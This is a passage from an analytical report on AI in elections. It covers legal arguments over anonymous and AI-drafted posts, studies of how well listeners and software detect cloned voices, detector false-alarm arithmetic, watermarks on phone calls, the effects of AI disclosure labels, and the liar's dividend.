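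There is a serious case against requiring people to disclose invented names or AI-drafted posts. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Supreme Court ruled for a woman whom the state had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. People may hide their names for good reasons, such as fear of an employer or a neighbour, and American political writing under invented names goes back to the Federalist Papers. People who write badly, or in a second language, may also want software to draft their posts without a label that might lead readers to ignore them.

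Enforcement would also put real people at risk. In 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to an early version of California's bot law that would have made platforms act on reports of suspected bots, because human users would have lost their accounts. The legislature removed that part. Meta estimated in late 2024 that 3 percent of Facebook accounts were fake. At that rate, a million accounts discussing an election would include 30,000 fakes. A detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of real users would flag 27,000 fakes and 9,700 real people. More than a quarter of those flagged would therefore be real people who had to prove they were human, and the anonymous ones could do so only by giving up their anonymity.

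McIntyre, however, never suggested that 200 neighbours had written her leaflets. The Ohio man is misleading people about how many voters agree with him, and that can influence someone who would have ignored one anonymous opinion. But the Court's later ruling on false claims to military medals makes it hard to punish a lie only because it is false, and a ban on multiple accounts would also affect novelists, parodists and people who keep their politics private from their family.

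Rules on payment, which the Supreme Court has treated more leniently, avoid most of these difficulties. A duty modelled on the British imprint would apply to a firm running accounts for a campaign without requiring unpaid citizens to give their names. Regulators would still need evidence of the payment. The Romanian tax authority found it in a marketplace's records, which nobody had requested before the vote.

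## Testing whether listeners notice cloned voices and whether labels help

Rules on synthetic voices depend more on whether people and software can detect a fake than rules about who paid for a post do. Investigators can trace a payment even if no reader suspects the account. Lawmakers require labels on synthetic voices partly because they assume that voters can't recognise a clone. Officials who have three hours to remove a fake need a quick way to confirm that it is fake. A label helps only if people notice it and draw the right conclusion from it. Researchers have tested each of these assumptions, though hardly ever with a real phone call.

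### Can people hear a clone?

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from two short recordings each and recruited 604 listeners online. They used software from ElevenLabs, the company whose tools produced the fake Biden voice.

About half of the listeners heard two clips in a row and, with no mention of AI, had to say whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was genuine and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical listener heard one person 83 percent of the time. The figure was 100 percent for two genuine clips of one speaker and 11 percent for two similar-sounding strangers. The remaining listeners heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was AI. They recognised 60.8 percent of the clones and 67.4 percent of the genuine voices, when guessing would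 have scored 50 percent. Longer clips made them more accurate. The average clip lasted about five seconds and the fake Biden spoke for 40, so the New Hampshire voters had more speech to judge by.

Tang and Groh (2026) got a lower figure for clones in *VIPBench*. They played pairs of clips to 1,290 listeners, using the voices of 100 public figures, and listeners matched a clone to its real speaker only 59 percent of the time. But they matched two genuine recordings of the same person, taken from different interviews, only 69 percent of the time. People sound different from one day and one microphone to the next, and listeners are bad at allowing for this. To pass as a senator, a clone therefore needs to resemble her only about as closely as her own recordings from different interviews resemble each other.

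In most of those trials the listener couldn't name the real speaker, as is true of many voters who get a call from a candidate for Congress. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 listening studies. Five put accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, and six others found lower figures. Knowing the voice may not help much. In one of those six studies, people who knew a university professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37 percent of the time.

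Gohsen and colleagues also tested whether distraction makes people worse at telling cloned voices from real ones, since voters may answer the phone while cooking. They gave 30 people a light memory task while playing them real and cloned newsreaders, and accuracy didn't generally fall. But a memory task with 30 people can't settle whether everyday distractions have an effect.

The most worrying result is that listeners in one study mistook genuine speech for fake more often than listeners had in 2021. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) repeated a 2021 online listening game with 1,768 players and 138 voice systems. Players caught 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as before, but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial products. Their accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent, so they called more than a third of real recordings fake. Some of the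 drop may come from the recordings, because the repeat used newer collections of genuine speech. The players also chose to play a game about spotting fakes, which attracts suspicious people and makes them more suspicious.

### Can software do better?

In the same game, a detector built by Müller and Choong was right 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for the players. If detectors did as well on phone calls, listeners' lower accuracy would matter less.

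Developers usually report a detector's equal error rate. A detector can be set to flag clips more or less readily. The equal error rate is its error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of genuine clips it wrongly flags. A rate of 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin.

According to *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026), the error rate of a well-known detector called AASIST rose from 1.73 percent to 23.7 percent when the fakes came from unfamiliar voice generators, and to 46.7 percent when the clips had also passed through the telephone network. Phone transmission barely affected a much simpler detector that used only four measurements of the voice's lowest resonance, but that detector was wrong more than a fifth of the time even on clean audio.

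Phone networks and messaging apps compress audio to save bandwidth, and this causes errors in deepfake detection. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) compares several codecs, the programs that compress and restore sound. Some left traces that made genuine speech look fake, while others removed the evidence of faking. An official who doesn't know how a clip was sent can't tell which error to expect.

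The test closest to an election setting, *Cloned Voices, Real Consequences* (Gris, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), used 2,000 genuine recordings of 40 members of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies and 36,000 fakes made from them with current cloning tools. The best of three detectors had an error rate of 33.8 percent on these recordings, compared with about 1 percent on a standard test. At its normal setting, it missed about a quarter of the fakes and flagged 42 percent of the genuine recordings. AASIST labeled nearly everything fake, including 90 percent of the genuine recordings.

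Gris and colleagues also changed only a few words in real speeches, for instance replacing "approved" with "rejected". These edits were harder to detect than complete fakes. The best detector processes only the first four seconds of a clip, so it could miss changes made after the opening sentence.

Companies market their detectors as more accurate than free ones. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), which promotes one such product, reports that nine of 11 freely downloadable detectors scored between 48 and 63 percent on current voices. It attributes the low scores to training data that predates the cloning tools now in use. But *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy on a collection of deepfakes shared on social media in 2024.

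Companies can also partly fix detectors' poor performance on phone calls through training. The detector in *Multi-Granularity Adaptive Time-Frequency Attention Framework for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), designed for phone and internet calls, performed well with several codecs but worse on some of them when the connection lost a lot of data. *SENTRY* (2026) points out that a useful defence must also reach a verdict in the first seconds of a call, whereas most existing tools analyse recordings afterwards.

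### Nine fakes among 58 warnings

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 clips of politicians are fake, a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine clips would flag 9 fakes and about 50 genuine clips, so only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings would be correct.

The other rows below apply the error rates from the experiments, and one better hypothetical detector, to the same 1,000 clips.

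| Who or what judges the clips | Fakes flagged (of 10) | Genuine clips flagged (of 990) | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 5% | 9 | 49 or 50 | 15% |
| Detector that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| Best detector in Gris and colleagues' test | 7 | About 416 | 2% |
| Players in Müller and Choong's game, against commercial voices | 6 | About 355 | 2% |

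An official who removed every flagged clip would take down about five genuine recordings for each fake in the first row, and far more in the last two rows. In a campaign, some of those genuine recordings would embarrass powerful people.

A detector's warnings are much more reliable when someone has already picked out the suspicious clips. If officials test only clips that a candidate has complained about, half of the 1,000 might be fake. The detector in the first row would then flag 450 fakes and 25 genuine clips, so about 95 percent of its warnings would be right. An election commission can therefore use a detector as a second opinion on a disputed clip. A platform that scans every upload, as India's 2026 rules push large platforms to do, will get a much higher share of false warnings and should have a person check them before it deletes anything.

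### Do watermarks survive a phone call?

Watermark detectors look for a signal that the provider deliberately added to the audio, so they can produce very few false alarms. It is harder to know how much of that signal reaches the voter. A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, so any part of the watermark outside that range is lost, and the network then compresses the rest.

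The EU code calls for durable watermarks, but that isn't evidence that any provider's watermark survives a phone call. Watermark designers have an advantage over people building detectors because they know in advance what the network will do to the signal and could place it within the frequency range that phone lines preserve. Still, regulators would be unwise to rely on watermarks in phone calls until providers publish detection rates for them.

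A watermark is strong evidence that a voice is synthetic, but it doesn't show whether the clone was authorised. The absence of a watermark proves very little, because a hoaxer can run an open cloning model on their own computer and leave out the watermarking step.

### Labels and the candidates who use them

In 2024 New York University's Center on Technology Policy showed people adverts for invented candidates in county commission races. About 1,000 people took part, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Some adverts carried the label that Michigan requires on deceptive uses of AI, some carried Florida's broader label, and some had no label.

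Scott Brennen, who led the research, described the results in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). The labels hurt the candidate who used AI, but the effects were small, partly because many viewers didn't notice the label. People gave lower ratings to candidates from their own party and those with no stated party, but not to candidates from the other party, probably because they already rated those as low as they would go.

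Attack adverts produced the result that surprised Brennen most. People who saw an advert without a label rated the attacker and the target about equally, while those who saw a label thought less of the attacker and no better of the target. If real voters behave the same way, the small notice on Mike Collins's fabricated video of Jon Ossoff might have slightly reduced trust in Collins among those who saw it, without improving Ossoff's reputation.

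The labels' wording also mattered. Florida's label named generative AI. Michigan's described the video as "manipulated" "by technical means", which many viewers took to mean ordinary editing, so a label could alert viewers to a problem and still mislead them about what it was.

*AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, in Campaigns and Elections, describes a test that the consultants' association, the AAPC, later ran through its foundation. The test used two versions of an advert for a mock mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions, and showed each with and without a disclaimer. Approval dropped sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version that contained no AI. Disclaimers in large type lowered trust, and many viewers missed those in small type.

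The AAPC represents people who make adverts and would prefer fewer labels, so its interpretation needs some caution. Its result agrees with New York University's, though, and the penalty on the advert made without AI shows that viewers were reacting to the label itself. The penalty therefore falls on an honest campaign that labels a faithful translation, but not on a person who makes hostile calls and leaves the label out. It also gives campaigns a reason to use the smallest type the law allows.

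### Knowing that it is AI, and believing it anyway

Labels change whether people think a picture shows a real event. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI-made or AI-altered images. On a scale from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic), a label lowered ratings of the AI images by about 0.09. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" worked equally well. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) found in an American experiment, *Labeling AI-generated media online*, that "AI-generated" had a weaker effect than harsher wording such as "Manipulated".

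A synthetic message can still be true, but some readers take an AI label as a warning that it is false. In two experiments with 11,044 people, reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labelling AI-made images lowered belief in political news posts even when their claims were accurate. In *It Works When It Works*, labels told people how an image was made without changing whether they believed what it showed. Because these results conflict, legislators can't assume that voters will read a label only as a note about how a message was made.

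Labels weaken the effect of arguments less than that of images. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans short messages about public policy, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Most people believed the label they saw, but the messages persuaded both groups equally. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found in a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people that an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited other effects. These findings fit the chatbot experiments in the previous section, in which people changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

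Labels do even less for the person imitated. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* summarises an experiment in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe fake footage of politicians but didn't remove the bad feelings it had created. Those feelings had largely faded by the end of the week, which would be too late for a clip that appears two days before polling.

### What labels do to everything else

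If some synthetic content carries a label, people may conclude that unlabelled content is genuine. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It matters because labelling is far from complete. Many AI adverts in the 2026 midterms, for example, had no label.

Pawelczyk and colleagues found the effect, but it was small. People who had seen labelled images rated unlabelled ones 0.019 higher on the same scale, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. Most of that rise seemed to come from genuine photographs, which people were right to trust more. The rise for unlabelled AI images was smaller and could have been due to chance.

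Other experiments found the opposite reaction, suspicion. In *It Works When It Works*, labels made some people more trusting of later images and others more sceptical, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a genuine press photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, and labels did little to correct the mistake. A general expectation that anything could be fake may threaten genuine content more than labels do.

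### From the laboratory to a call two days before the vote

Barrington and colleagues' 60.8 percent detection rate is almost no use for estimating how many people the 9,581 New Hampshire calls fooled. It would give about 3,750, but many people won't have answered. No researcher had just asked those who did whether the voice was real, so they should have been easier to fool. But they also had clues that the experiments removed. Biden's voice is famous, and it is odd for a president to say that not voting would help his own party. All three voters who sued Steve Kramer had recognised the call as a fake, though people who sue over a call are hardly typical.

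The experiments also recorded only how participants rated voices, adverts and candidates, not whether they later voted. This matters because even a small effect on belief could keep someone from voting, while a large one might make no difference if that person had already voted by post.

None of these label experiments used a phone call. Their labels were mostly on-screen text, which a viewer can reread. India and the EU code both put the audio label at the start, when a voter may still be working out who is calling. She may miss the label, or hang up as soon as she hears it, even if the call has truthful information about her polling station.

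Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, say little is known about AI's effects outside the laboratory because data are limited and disclosure of political advertising is weak. A campaign could fill part of this gap cheaply by phoning 20,000 voters who have agreed to automated calls. Each would hear a reminder to vote in the candidate's cloned voice, and a random half of the calls would start with a spoken AI notice. The campaign's own records would show who hung up, and American states record who voted. With 10,000 people in each group, researchers could detect a difference in turnout of about two percentage points. No one could ethically run the same test with a hostile clone, so researchers will probably have to infer its effect on turnout.

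### The liar's dividend

Voters' growing distrust of real recordings helps politicians who have said something they regret. Once everyone knows that fakes exist, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake, a benefit that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend". Politicians dismissed real recordings as fake before good voice clones existed. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his derogatory remarks about women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine.

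In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing true scandals as fake. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then read a statement dismissing the story as false. When the scandal came as a written report, the denial raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. When participants saw a video of it, the denial mostly failed. The denials didn't reduce general trust in the media in either case.

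A smaller experiment found that falsely claiming a recording is a deepfake can help a politician when the recording is a video too. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of an American state politician slurring through a speech, supposedly drunk. Some then read an apology and others a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale for leadership, the politician scored a little over 4 among people who read the false claim and about 3 among those who read the apology. People who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

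The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence in their video experiments, whereas Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology, which admits that the politician was drunk. Lying may therefore work better than apologising but no better than staying silent. Most of the German participants were students, and they were judging unfamiliar politicians from another country, of whom they had no earlier opinion. The video experiments still leave some reason for concern, because they predate the most recent generation of tools.

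Neither team tested audio alone, which is how many political leaks arrive. Audio gives the listener no face or room to check, so it probably falls somewhere between text and video. Detectors also make mistakes on low-quality audio such as secretly recorded phone calls. A politician who ran a genuine recording through a detector like the best one in the Brazilian test would have had a 42 percent chance of getting a report that classified it as fake.

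Fact-checkers therefore need evidence beyond the sound to judge a leaked recording, such as the original file, the phone that recorded it, a second recording or someone who was in the room. Singapore's removal procedure relies on the candidate's own declaration and requires none of this evidence.
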